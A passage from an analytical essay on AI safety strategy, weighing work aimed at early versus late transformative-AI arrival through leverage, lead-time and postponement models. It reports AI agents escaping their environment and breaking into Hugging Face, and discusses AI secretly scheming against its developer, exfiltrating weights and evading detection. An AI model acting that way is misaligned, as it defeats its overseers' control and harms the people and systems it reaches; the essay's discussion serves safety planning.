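Planning for early arrival is also easier because less will have changed. In *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022), Holden Karnofsky proposed answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the present one. He then led the funder Open Philanthropy, and wanted to know how serious the threat from misaligned AI was so that it could make more grants. He found such questions hard to answer about a development that might be decades away. For a 2028 arrival, his assumption is close to what a planner would forecast anyway. The planner can name the likely companies,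 describe how they train their models and say who will be president.

The advantage seems real but modest. Cotton-Barratt's calculation uses a figure of 1.5 for it, the median of his colleagues' five estimates, which ranged from 0.5 to 3. An estimate of 0.5 would mean that today's work suits the later problem better.

An old guess of Kokotajlo's can help test whether anyone can know which project will build transformative AI first. When a critic in his thread doubted it, Kokotajlo gave odds for the case in which transformative AI arrived within seven years: 40% OpenAI, 20% DeepMind and 40% somebody else. The critic asked why it would not be a team at Facebook or Amazon, or a secretive trading firm with a large budget.

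Those seven years end in late 2027. OpenAI and DeepMind are still among the leaders, but Anthropic, whose rate of progress changed many forecasts in November 2026, did not exist when Kokotajlo wrote. His 40% for "somebody else" covered this possibility, so the forecast has held up reasonably well. But it would have been a poor basis for a detailed plan, because nobody in 2020 could have prepared to work with Anthropic's managers. The technology was easier to foresee than the companies. People in the thread were already arguing about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and large language models are still the leading technology.

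Suppose, for illustration, that a detailed plan works only if the same company leads, the same training method dominates and the same officials hold office, and that each of these has an independent 10% chance of changing every year. The plan has only a 53% chance of surviving two years and a 6% chance of surviving nine, so it is about nine times as likely to still work if AI arrives in two years rather than nine. A plan that relies on only one of the three has an 81% chance of surviving two years and a 39% chance of surviving nine, which makes it only about twice as likely to work at the earlier date.

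Predictability therefore helps the most fragile plans most. Ord concludes that anyone who takes later dates seriously should be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world. He points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote.

Another participant in the 2020 thread thought that people might have less influence over the periods they can predict best. In a chaotic system, the effects of a small push are easy to calculate over a short period, but the push cannot move the system far in that time. Over a long period it can move the system almost anywhere, but nobody can calculate where. Kokotajlo replied that early arrival is different because the important events would all fall within the next few years, which leaves plenty to influence. He is right about how much is at stake in those years, but that does not show that a particular person can affect any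 of it.

### Access to the people building AI

Kokotajlo thought he could have more influence if AI arrived soon because some people in his circle already worked at the leading projects, which seemed at least somewhat concerned about safety. If transformative AI arrived later, he wrote, a less sympathetic company or a national government might build it instead. He expected to have influence through ideas that passed from person to person until they reached someone building AI or deciding whether to deploy it. That chain was short in the United States, where his former boss lived in the same house as a top OpenAI researcher. The chain to anyone important in China was much longer, and his ideas were in English.

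Kokotajlo described this chain to the participant who had raised chaotic systems. That participant had already told him that his social influence in both Asia and the West looked negligible, and that it would not necessarily follow his country's fortunes, just as one person's income need not follow GDP. Kokotajlo answered the first point by saying that only relative influence mattered. The formula supports him, since an actor with tiny leverage at every date should still spend effort where that leverage is greatest. But a ratio between two very small numbers is hard to estimate, and a person could be wrong about it by a factor of ten without ever finding out.

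Knowing people inside a company also does not guarantee influence over what the company does. Kokotajlo faced the objection that "we" might not be able to shift much if AI came soon, because a strong economic incentive and widely known techniques would make it hard to stop. In 2026, a reader of Greenblatt's arguments went further, saying that AI companies exist to build artificial general intelligence and that their structure gives employees no way to choose otherwise. Another reader objected that those employees still decide every day to work there. Delaney makes the narrower and more defensible claim that policy and governance work inside AI developers can matter even if arrival is very close. For example, an employee may be able to improve how a company tests a model even with no say over whether the company builds it.

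Access to government may be a reason to favour later dates. Delaney's reasons to plan for later arrival include the view that the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety regulation. The administration's term ends just after Levin's early period does. Someone whose plan depends on new federal rules might have more leverage after the term ends, though nobody knows whether the next president will be more receptive. Ord is fairly hopeful about what governments could do, and argued in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China were both possible.

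Access also changes over a career. Many people in AI safety are young, and Delaney expects them to be more senior and influential if AI takes longer. Under the same list of advice, staff at leading AI companies and people in key government roles would concentrate on very early arrival, and high-school students on later arrival, even if they all agreed about the forecast. A multiplier that includes access can describe one person or organisation but not the whole field, and a survey median such as the one Levin used hides the differences between people.

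### Thinking about near things

Greenblatt also thinks that people who aim at early arrival find it easier to work in "near mode", the practical, detailed way people think about things close to them, and that this has several benefits, mostly in avoiding biases. This argument is about how well people use what they know, whereas predictability is about how much they can know about a date. Two researchers with the same facts may reason differently because one is planning next year's experiments and the other is picturing 2045.

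Recent changes in AI safety work give this some support. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told Wiblin that the work used to mean theorising or trying to persuade other people to care, with little feedback either way. He now sees many well-defined projects with clear goals, and listed 39 he would like somebody to do. Clear goals help people learn faster because they can tell whether a project has worked.

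But those projects are concrete because they deal with AI systems that already exist, and that is true whenever transformative AI arrives. A better method for catching dishonest answers from today's models has the same clear goal even if the critical date turns out to be 2040. The date affects how much of the method will still be useful by then, which is the predictability argument again. If near mode has a separate benefit, it is that people choose better projects, and Greenblatt doesn't estimate how much better.

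People may also work too much on early arrival because they like things to be close and concrete, as Cotton-Barratt noted in 2015. He thought that fear of looking silly was probably a stronger influence in the other direction. If someone gives early arrival a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, that chance will look in hindsight as if it was practically zero. It is hard to ask anyone to spend 20 years on something that will probably seem a waste of time afterwards.

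That balance has probably shifted. In late 2026, a researcher who prepares for AI to arrive in 2028 agrees with several prominent forecasters and will be proved right or wrong in only two years. Preparing for early arrival is now less embarrassing, but close and concrete work is still appealing, so the bias that Cotton-Barratt considered weaker may now be the one to correct for. Someone who already gives early dates extra weight for other reasons should be wary of adding more because the work is concrete.

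### More dangerous dates

Most people in this debate think AI takeover is more likely if AI arrives early. Forethought gives several reasons. Fewer people will have worked on preventing it, science will have had less time to produce useful ideas, and AI may improve faster once it automates its own development. The most promising safeguards use trusted, weaker models to train and monitor stronger ones, and they are less useful if the next model is far ahead of them.

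Present actors may not have more influence if AI arrives soon. Forethought's strongest counterargument is that today's methods may be unusually safe. Developers first train current models on human writing, which gives the models a deep understanding of human values before any attempt to make them behave well. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would not begin with that understanding. Developers would probably use today's methods if AI arrives soon, but they might use less safe ones if it arrives later. Kokotajlo also argued in 2020 that takeoff would be faster if AI arrived late, because more computing power would be available when somebody found the missing idea.

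Even if early arrival is riskier, work aimed at it doesn't necessarily do more good, because a danger can be so great that nothing helps. A simple rule covers both the case where higher risk makes work more useful and the case where it makes work less useful. In this rule, p is the chance of catastrophe if AI arrives at a given date (in the break-even test, p was the chance of early arrival).

The rule assumes that a given amount of work cuts the odds of catastrophe by the same percentage, whatever they were before. If that cut is 10% and the probability of catastrophe, p, is 50%, the odds fall from 1 to 0.9 and p falls by 2.6 percentage points. If p is 10%, the same work lowers it by only 0.9 points, because there was little risk to remove. If p is 95%, the work lowers it by only 0.5 points, because the odds are still about 17 to 1, down from 19 to 1.

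For small amounts of work, these effects are approximately proportional to p(1−p). To see why, let z be the natural logarithm of the odds, so that p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). Work that cuts the odds by a fixed percentage lowers z by a fixed amount, and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1−p). This slope is 0.09 at p = 10%, 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. It is largest at 50%, where the outcome is most uncertain, much as a vote matters most in a close election.

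The leverage ratio that comes from risk alone is p(1−p) for early arrival divided by p(1−p) for later arrival.

| Risk if early | Risk if later | p(1−p) if early | p(1−p) if later | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

If early arrival is riskier than late arrival, it has more leverage when the two risks add up to less than 100%, and less leverage when they add up to more. On this ground, a person who puts the early risk at 60% and the late risk at 30% should favour early dates, but a person who puts them at 80% and 40% should not.

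When every risk is low, 1−p is close to 1 and leverage is almost proportional to the risk. Delaney calls this argument "firefighting". Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect much of the danger to come from unusually early arrival. If, for example, half the probability of catastrophe comes from the earliest 20% of arrival dates, the risk must be about four times as high for those dates as for later ones. With risks of 20% and 5%, the rule gives a leverage ratio of 3.4.

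Differences in risk alone seldom produce the ratio of 4 that Ord's forecast requires for arrival by early 2031. For example, risks of 50% and 10% give a ratio of 2.8. Multiplying that by the 1.5 for predictability gives 4.2, which is just enough.

If each doubling of effort cuts the odds of a bad outcome by the same percentage, leverage is proportional to p(1−p) ÷ x, where p is the risk and x is the total effort. Multiplying by neglectedness (1 ÷ x) is therefore not double counting, even though the risk is lower at later dates partly because more people will have worked on the problem. The extra workers lower the remaining risk, and they also make each new worker a smaller addition to the total.

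The rule can badly overstate leverage for someone who is unsure how hard the problem is. Suppose a person gives a 50% chance to a world where making AI safe is easy and the risk p is 2%, and a 50% chance to a world where it is nearly impossible and p is 98%. The overall risk is 50%, for which p(1−p) is at its maximum of 0.25. But p(1−p) is about 0.02 in each world, so the true average is about 0.02, less than a tenth of the maximum. A 50% risk implies high leverage only if it reflects an outcome that people could change.

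### When early arrival looks almost hopeless

The bottom rows of the table describe people who think early arrival would almost certainly be fatal. For them, the higher risk is a reason to plan for later dates. Under this rule, someone who gives early arrival a 50% probability, and puts the risk at 95% if AI arrives early and 50% if it arrives later, would give early arrival only 16% of their attention.

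Delaney lists this argument as "playing to your outs". Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took the phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by trying to limit the damage. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game and play as though one of them will come, even if that is unlikely. Ladish was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had written that humanity was very likely doomed and should try to improve the log odds of its survival (z above, with the sign reversed). Ladish agreed with the aim but found Yudkowsky's name for it, "dying with dignity", demotivating.

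Ladish's essay was about motivation and strategy in general. Applied to arrival dates, its reasoning suggests preparing for late dates, because if humanity survives, AI probably came late. Considering only survival goes too far, because weighting each date by its chance of survival, 1−p, gives most weight to the safest dates, when little help is needed. Weighting each date by its chance of catastrophe, p, gives most weight to the most dangerous dates, when help may make little difference. The rule multiplies the two probabilities, so it favours dates on which the result is still in doubt.

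Ladish also warned against planning around "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely assumptions that people adopt because they make the problem easier. A pessimist who assumes that AI will arrive in 2045 because that leaves time for a pleasant research programme is making this mistake. An out has to be real, and a player who has none should look for one. Ladish thought it reasonable to pick something that any successful plan would need and work on it, even if the other parts seemed unlikely to come together. A pessimist who thinks survival depends on a delay, and works to bring one about, may therefore be pursuing a real out.

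If AI arrives late only because governments or companies agreed to hold off, somebody had to secure that agreement before the date when AI would otherwise have arrived. A pessimist who hopes for such a delay therefore has urgent work to do now, much of it the same political work that someone worried about AI arriving in 2028 would choose.

### Who is persuaded, and how far

Greenblatt holds this view most strongly. Replying to Ord's March essay, he agreed with keeping a wide distribution of dates, but thought most people, or at least most of the quality-weighted labour supply, should still focus on short timelines. He thought early-arrival scenarios offered more leverage because they were more neglected, easier to target, riskier and easier to think about. He acknowledged that the argument from risk depended on his own view of how high the risk was, as the p(1−p) rule implies.

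Greenblatt had two further reasons. He expected work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI came later, and thought the reverse was less true in practice. He also thought early arrival was likely, giving even odds of full automation of AI R&D within five years, which puts the break-even ratio at 1. In August he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected it around 2030 or 2031, so his view had hardly changed. If "short" means those five years, his conclusion needs only a slight advantage in leverage and depends mostly on his forecast.

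One reader questioned Greenblatt's assumption that focusing on early arrival does little harm if AI comes later. As an example, the reader said Anthropic had reasoned that AI might come soon and that the company should therefore be at the frontier to make AI safe, and had then pushed the frontier forward. If that account is right, expecting AI early can also hasten its arrival.

Kuhan weighed similar considerations in 2023 and found the case for focusing on short timelines moderately stronger, giving the most weight to neglectedness. Some readers of the drafts disagreed, and Kuhan made a partial exception for very young and inexperienced people, who may have little to offer until they have trained.

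Delaney is more tentative still. Delaney lists four reasons to act on shorter timelines, which are neglectedness, predictability, the need to deal with urgent problems first, and the ease of switching to later dates if AI hasn't arrived. The five reasons to act on longer ones are career growth, work that has to happen in sequence, a possibly more receptive government, the value of focusing on scenarios where success is possible, and the chance of a better long-run future. Delaney finds it hard to weigh these against each other, but thinks the reasons for shorter timelines are "a bit stronger" and suggests perhaps focusing on the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution instead of the median.

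Dates before the 30th percentile would get half the attention if the leverage ratio were about 2.3. Levin's weights imply a ratio of about 4.4 for the years before 2029. Cotton-Barratt's two models gave ratios of 3 and 15 with a much later cut-off.

Planning for the 30th percentile would move Greenblatt's central date from early 2031 to about early 2029. It would move Ord's from 2038 to roughly 2033, still later than Greenblatt's unadjusted date. Part of that gap comes from their different thresholds, but Ord would change his plans more by adopting Greenblatt's forecast than by adopting Delaney's view of leverage.

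## When too little time remains to act

A project that finishes too late to help has no leverage, however few other people are working on the problem. Neglectedness alone would make leverage keep rising as the arrival date got closer, but nobody could do much if AI arrived tomorrow. Lead times therefore limit the case for giving early dates more weight, especially for people whose work is slow.

### How long projects take

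Companies can change their own practices fastest. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI responded faster to an incident in August, when its AI agents escaped the environment they were meant to stay in and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development by 9 September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

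In both cases the company could decide for itself. An outsider who wants the same change has to persuade the company first, which could take weeks or years.

Laws take longer. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, took about a year. It entered the state legislature in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. Counting a stricter bill by the same senator, which the governor vetoed in 2024, the whole effort took nearly two years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties following later.

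Treaties can take even longer. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958 and signed a partial ban in August 1963. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, set out a plan for AI that could replace a top company researcher by 2027. Hobbhahn assumed that two or three years would bring no major treaty and no major new laws in the United States or Britain, and left both out of the plan.

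Training people also takes years. The policy degree in Levin's example lasts two years, and a doctorate often takes five or more. Forethought thinks a 2027 arrival would leave little time to train new researchers or bring them into existing projects. Funders would also struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars so quickly. Outreach to high-school students is slower still, as is support for candidates in junior political offices, who may need several elections to reach a position with much influence over AI.

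### A peak in the middle

A simple model shows how lead times change the leverage curve. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An actor can start four projects today, which take one, three, five and ten years. They might be a new company practice that outsiders have to argue for, a law, a treaty and a career leading to high office. All four are equally valuable, but each has value only if the actor completes it before AI arrives. Meanwhile, other people's effort grows by 25% a year, so the actor's contribution becomes a smaller part of the total. If AI arrives in T years,

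leverage = share of projects complete by year T ÷ 1.25^T

If AI arrives in three years, the actor completes two of the four projects. By then, others' effort has grown by a factor of 1.95, so leverage is 0.5 ÷ 1.95, or about 0.26. The table repeats the calculation for other dates and for growth of 10% a year. Its last column leaves out lead times and counts only the growth in others' effort.

| AI arrives in | Share of projects complete | Leverage with 25% growth | Leverage with 10% growth | 25% growth, ignoring lead times |
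|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 3 years | 1/2 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 5 years | 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 10 years | 1 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

With 25% growth, leverage is highest for arrival in three years and almost as high for arrival in five. With 10% growth, the peak moves to five years, and even arrival in ten years has slightly more leverage than arrival in three. Both growth rates are plausible, since they are the ends of the range Forethought gives for effective altruism's past growth.

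Lead times also shrink the advantage of early dates over late ones. With 25% growth, neglectedness alone would give arrival in three years 4.8 times as much leverage as arrival in ten, but including lead times cuts the ratio to 2.4. With 10% growth, the ratio falls from 1.9 to just under 1, so the advantage disappears.

The effect is greatest at the earliest dates. If AI arrives in two years, the actor will have completed only one project. Its leverage is about 0.65 times what it would be for arrival in five years if others' effort grows quickly, and 0.44 times if it grows slowly. Levin gave the years before 2029 a multiplier of 3, but an actor like the one in the model should use one closer to 0.5, which cut those years' share of attention from 44% to 8%.

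The exact position of the peak means little. If the ten-year project were worth as much as the other three together, the peak with 10% growth would move from five years to ten. The model also makes leverage jump when the actor completes a project and then fall until the next completion, which is why arrival in two years comes out worse than arrival in one. With dozens of projects of different lengths, the curve would be smoother. Real projects can also help before they are complete, since a half-finished research programme may already have produced a useful test.

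A less obvious assumption is that the actor has to spread effort across all four projects. This suits a large funder, because the one-year project can absorb only so much money, but a lone researcher can spend the whole year on that project and lose nothing by ignoring the others. For that researcher, the last column of the table is a better guide, and it shows the highest leverage for arrival in one year.

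Forethought similarly thinks that work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI R&D becomes fully automated in two to ten years. It suggests that people who can start useful work immediately focus on the early end of that range, and funders on the late end. The range also depends on how good Forethought expects the future to be for each date, so the model supports only part of its reasoning.

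### The deadline may come before arrival, or after it

A project can also finish before AI arrives and still be too late. Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that planners should care about the "point of no return", the day people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thought that day might come years before anyone deployed a superhuman AI system.

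He gave three examples. A company might have a superhuman system locked up but not know how to make it safe, while rivals were about to build their own and there was no time to convince them of the danger. Much weaker systems might earn so much money that political opposition made a slowdown impossible. Or AI might become very good at persuasion before it was good at anything else, and leave public debate too divided for anyone to take the risk seriously.

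One reader of *AI timelines and points of no return* places the point of no return at the moment when a misaligned AI system could escape detection even by powerful people, or when they could detect it but do nothing about it. In the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, that moment comes when the company clears a system it had suspected of being misaligned. The AI has not yet taken over, and little has visibly changed.

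The point of no return may not be a single day. Kokotajlo accepted that people might lose their influence gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. A planner can still use a rough date. If the point of no return comes a year before arrival, every project has one year less, and the whole curve in the model moves one year later. With 25% growth, the peak moves from three years to four. If AI arrives in one year, leverage is zero.

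The deadline can also fall after arrival, since some important decisions may come later, as Levin argued. Hobbhahn's plan depends on this. In his default scenario, the first AI able to replace top researchers works mostly on safety and does a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year. If people keep their influence for two years after arrival, then arrival in one year leaves three years to work, and leverage in the model is 0.26 instead of 0.20.

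Kokotajlo and Levin can both be right if they count from different thresholds. People may still have a lot of influence in the months after AI automates AI R&D, but almost none once superintelligence exists. Anyone who estimates lead times therefore needs to ask when the work would stop being useful, and the date AI arrives is only a first guess at that.

### Who can act within months

The main reply to the objection is that some people don't have long lead times. Someone whose projects all take a year or less can finish them by any arrival date in the table. The last column then applies to them, and their leverage is highest if AI arrives in a year.

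Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, considered how few such people might be enough. He imagined an AI company that is rushing and does not take misalignment seriously, but has ten employees who do. They have perhaps 3% of its computing power and little political capital. The company will drop their safety measures if these need many resources or make colleagues' work harder. Shlegeris thought that ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially by gathering evidence of danger, adding safeguards to the company's internal use of AI and doing alignment research. People outside could help by developing methods that the ten could adopt with few resources.

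Several commenters thought this too hopeful. One said that almost every useful measure affects somebody's work, and expected the group to get about 0.3% of the computing power, though that would be enough for some useful research. Another warned that the company might stop information passing between teams, avoid hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most important work into a small secret group. The commenters also doubted that ten researchers picked at random would achieve much, and one participant agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

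The events of autumn 2026 support only part of the reply. They show that AI companies can change course within weeks or months, but not that ten worried employees with little money can make them do it. In one case Anthropic's chief executive publicly backed embedded evaluators, and in the other OpenAI stopped work after a serious incident. The reply therefore works best for senior managers, the people they listen to, and officials who already have the legal power they need. It is weaker for new employees, and weaker still for students who hope to be hired.

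Another commenter had spent several years arguing that AI would arrive between 2026 and 2028, and thought people neglected such dates because planning for them felt hard. If so, the objection would be partly self-defeating, because if everyone whose work might be too slow turns to later dates, including those who could have found something quick to do, the few quick projects will be understaffed.

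### Preparing plans in advance

People can also shorten lead times by doing part of the work before anyone asks for it. The last round of the test-ban talks, held in Moscow in July 1963, took less than two weeks. The negotiators moved that quickly because their governments had spent nearly five years arguing about what a ban should cover and how to check compliance.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is an attempt at some of this preparation for AI. It describes how humanity could delay superintelligence until 2040, and comes with separate plans for verification and for dealing with secret AI projects. In the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal and use the extra time to solve alignment. If the two governments ever decided to negotiate, their officials would already have plans to work from.

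The AI Futures Project also argued that the US government could already make companies slow frontier development and could set up the rules quickly, though more preparation would make them cheaper and more effective. A commenter replied that no existing law allows this and that passing one would take too long. Preparation can shorten only part of that delay. Experts can draft technical rules before a crisis, but they can't bring the vote forward, and a finished draft may go unused for years.

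Slowing AI development gives every other project more time, but modest measures add very little. Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland (2026) estimated the resulting delays in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assuming that companies apply each waiting period to every improvement. The figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

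| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has committed to trying the 14-day version. Two weeks could let an evaluator finish testing a model, but would rarely determine whether a law passes in time. Even two months would make a difference only for a bill that was already close to passing. Lifland estimated that delaying one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. That is probably a slight underestimate.

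### Plans for one to three years

Anyone who thinks AI may arrive in the next three years still has to decide what to do. Hobbhahn wrote his January 2025 plan for a company that expected to build AI able to replace its top researchers by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. He thought anyone who gave such dates more than a 10% chance should want a plan for them.

With so little time, Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. The company must protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that neither a hostile government nor the AI itself could copy them. It must also ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not secretly working against the company, or at least that any such scheme fails. Hobbhahn assumed no major scientific breakthroughs, so both goals relied on improved versions of existing methods. He thought his suggestions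 were far from sufficient, and asked the companies to publish their own detailed plans so that outsiders could criticise them.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted plans by how much time political support could secure for safety work. Strong international cooperation might secure ten years, and the US government one to three. A leading company acting alone might use a lead of two to nine months. With hardly any support, safety work would fall to a small team inside the company, much like Shlegeris's ten people. These categories are useful because the time available doesn't depend only on the arrival date. Two planners who expect the same date may choose different projects because one expects governments to intervene and the other does not.

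By November 2026, some of the plans allowed less than a year. Mowshowitz reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, thought AI might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Häggström adds in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing was.

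Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, worked out what such dates would mean for people's jobs. Jurkovic thought the median date for superintelligence, if nobody slowed development, might be early 2028. In many of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe would then require a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to 12 months. Jurkovic believed that most people doing nontechnical work on AI safety had plans that would pay off too late, and suggested three alternatives:

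- Persuade AI companies to slow down or pause without waiting for governments.
- Lobby California for a law or an executive order that would force them to.
- Lobby Congress or the Trump administration, but only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in happens within six months.

The California option looks the hardest to fit into the time available. SB 53 took about a year to go from a new bill to a law in force, and it required much less of companies than a pause would. An executive order could be faster. Persuading companies could be the fastest option, but a company may refuse to stop unless its rivals do too.

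Jurkovic recommended that technical researchers outside the companies do work that would make a pause possible, such as measuring how much of AI research is already automated and how companies divide their computing power. They could also investigate incidents that happen inside the companies and collect evidence of danger. Company staff could help by giving them access and time. Some people should keep working on alignment, in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

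Lifland wants companies to stop AI R&D as soon as possible, which would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. He then wants the two countries to negotiate a long slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei also wants to slow down, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mostly about what governments would do and how soon anyone could make AI safe, and a better estimate of the arrival date would not settle that disagreement.

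People who can't do anything useful within a year can still prepare to help if AI arrives after 2027. The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* suggests this to readers who can't contribute yet, and tells readers to act with urgency but without certainty.

Forecasts can move faster than such people can change their plans. Jurkovic's earlier guide, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, assumed a median of 2027 for artificial general intelligence. In February 2026, Jurkovic moved the median to the end of 2029 because progress in 2025 had been slower than predicted. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, it went back to around the end of 2027. Someone who began a two-year project in February 2026 expected to finish almost two years before the median date, but by November the project was due to finish a few weeks after it.

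## Preparations that can wait and preparations that must start early

The postponement argument for concentrating on early arrival is based on the fact that people will have longer to prepare for AI if it takes longer to arrive. Preparation for AI in 2028 has to happen before then, but preparation for AI in 2040 can wait until the 2030s, and will be unnecessary if AI arrives first. One reader of Delaney's post on choosing timelines thought this was the most relevant argument in the debate, and concluded that people should do short-timelines work now and long-timelines work later, if there is still time.

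For the same reason, switching from short timelines to long ones is easier than the reverse, as Delaney noted. If AI doesn't arrive in 2028, someone who prepared for that year has time to make a new plan, while someone who prepares for 2040 and learns in 2027 that AI is a few months away has no time to do so.

The argument assumes that work for late arrival loses little by waiting. This is true of some work and badly wrong about the rest.

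### Five hundred people and two dates

In 2023, Kuhan illustrated the argument with a toy case. A planner has 500 people, and nobody else will ever work on making AI safe. AI will arrive in exactly 10 years or exactly 20, with equal probability. The planner must commit to a plan now and wants each date to receive the same total amount of work.

To give both dates the same total amount of work, the planner has to put all 500 people on the earlier date for the first decade. The obvious plan of assigning 250 people to each date gives each one 2,500 person-years in that decade. If AI has not arrived by then, all 500 people turn to the later date and add another 5,000 person-years over the next decade, which brings its total to 7,500, three times as much as the earlier date received.

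Equal totals may seem an arbitrary goal. But suppose that every doubling of the work on a date does the same amount of good, which is the assumption behind the weighting formula, and that the two dates differ only in probability. Let p be the probability of the earlier date, A the work available before it, and B the work available between the two dates. The planner chooses x, the amount of work for the earlier date, to maximise

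p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(A + B − x)

The best x is p × (A + B). The earlier date deserves its probability share of all the work that anyone will ever do, but that work has to come entirely out of the first period. As a share of the first period's work, it is

p × (1 + B ÷ A), up to a limit of 100%

In Kuhan's case, A and B are equal, so the earlier date gets a share of the decade equal to twice its probability. That is the whole decade at a probability of 50% and two-fifths of it at 20%.

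Kuhan expected the workforce to grow. This strengthens the argument, because more of the total work then falls in the second decade. The table shows the share of the first decade's work that should go to preparing for the earlier date.

| Size of the workforce | Early arrival 10% likely | 20% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves after the first decade | 15% | 30% | 75% |
| Stays the same | 20% | 40% | 100% |
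| Grows 10% a year | 36% | 72% | 100% |
| Grows 25% a year | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 25% growth, a one-in-ten chance of early arrival is enough to justify spending every working hour for ten years on preparing for it. Even then, the earlier date receives only about a ninth as much work as the later one would. The first row also applies if the workforce stays the same but the second date comes only five years after the first.

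The formula favours the earlier date because the later one will receive more work in total. A multiplier for neglectedness already accounts for that work, so a planner who applies both counts the second decade's work twice.

The case also depends on the fact that labour can't be saved. An hour that a researcher doesn't use in 2027 is lost. Money can be saved, as Kuhan noted, so a foundation with a fixed endowment can spend everything now and have nothing left for later. For that foundation, B is zero, and the formula weights the earlier date by its probability alone. The foundation may still want to delay its spending on the later date, but it should set the money aside.

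### When the later workers are machines

The workforce might grow far faster than 25% a year if AI systems join it. *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026) applies the postponement argument to AI strategy, the study of how the transition to advanced AI might go and what to do about it. At some point AI will give people perhaps 100 times today's capacity for such research, and the essay's rough guess is that this will happen in about five years, with a range from 1.5 to 15. It recommends focusing on decisions that people must make before then, and postponing most work on questions such as how to govern space or what legal system could include superintelligent agents. If later work increased a hundredfold, the formula would assign all present work to the early period even if p were only 1%.

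A commenter replied that this argument requires near-certainty about the later help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will do almost none. Working on the question today is then worth about half what it would be if no help were coming. A person's best topic is often more than twice as good as their next best, so halving its value need not change what they work on. If the chance of help is 90%, the value falls to about a tenth, which is a much stronger reason to wait.

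The two sides disagreed about whether 90% is plausible. The commenter thought it would be hard to reach, because outsiders might not have access to the best systems, AI might become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy, and people might need the answers early so the ideas have time to spread. The defender of postponement compared the situation to the centuries before the industrial revolution, when people could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

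However, the essay's argument covers only preparations that consist of thinking. Another commenter pointed out that other preparations have delays that no amount of intelligence removes, and gave monitoring and defences against biological threats as an example. Laboratories take time to build, and political coalitions may too.

Slow research might help even if AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that people can start long research programmes now and let AI systems continue them. If that works, a ten-year programme isn't wasted when AI arrives in year three. But one reader noted that someone who plans to hand work over in a couple of years should have somewhat different priorities from someone who expects to finish it. For a handover, clear problem statements and records of failed approaches, for instance, might matter more than early results.

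### Work that helps at more than one date

In practice, much of the work done for one arrival date would also help at the other, unlike in the toy case, where none of it does. Kuhan suspected that work for early dates carries over to late ones better than the reverse. Research on how to supervise powerful models, American AI regulation and better governance inside AI companies could help at either date. Outreach to high-school students and moving to a more influential country, then waiting years for citizenship, would help little if AI comes early.

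The break-even test can include this. Suppose work aimed at early arrival keeps a fraction e of its value if AI comes late, and work aimed at late arrival keeps a fraction f of its value if AI comes early. A day aimed at the early date is then worth more than a day aimed at the late one if the leverage ratio r satisfies

r > (1 − p) ÷ p × (1 − e) ÷ (1 − f)
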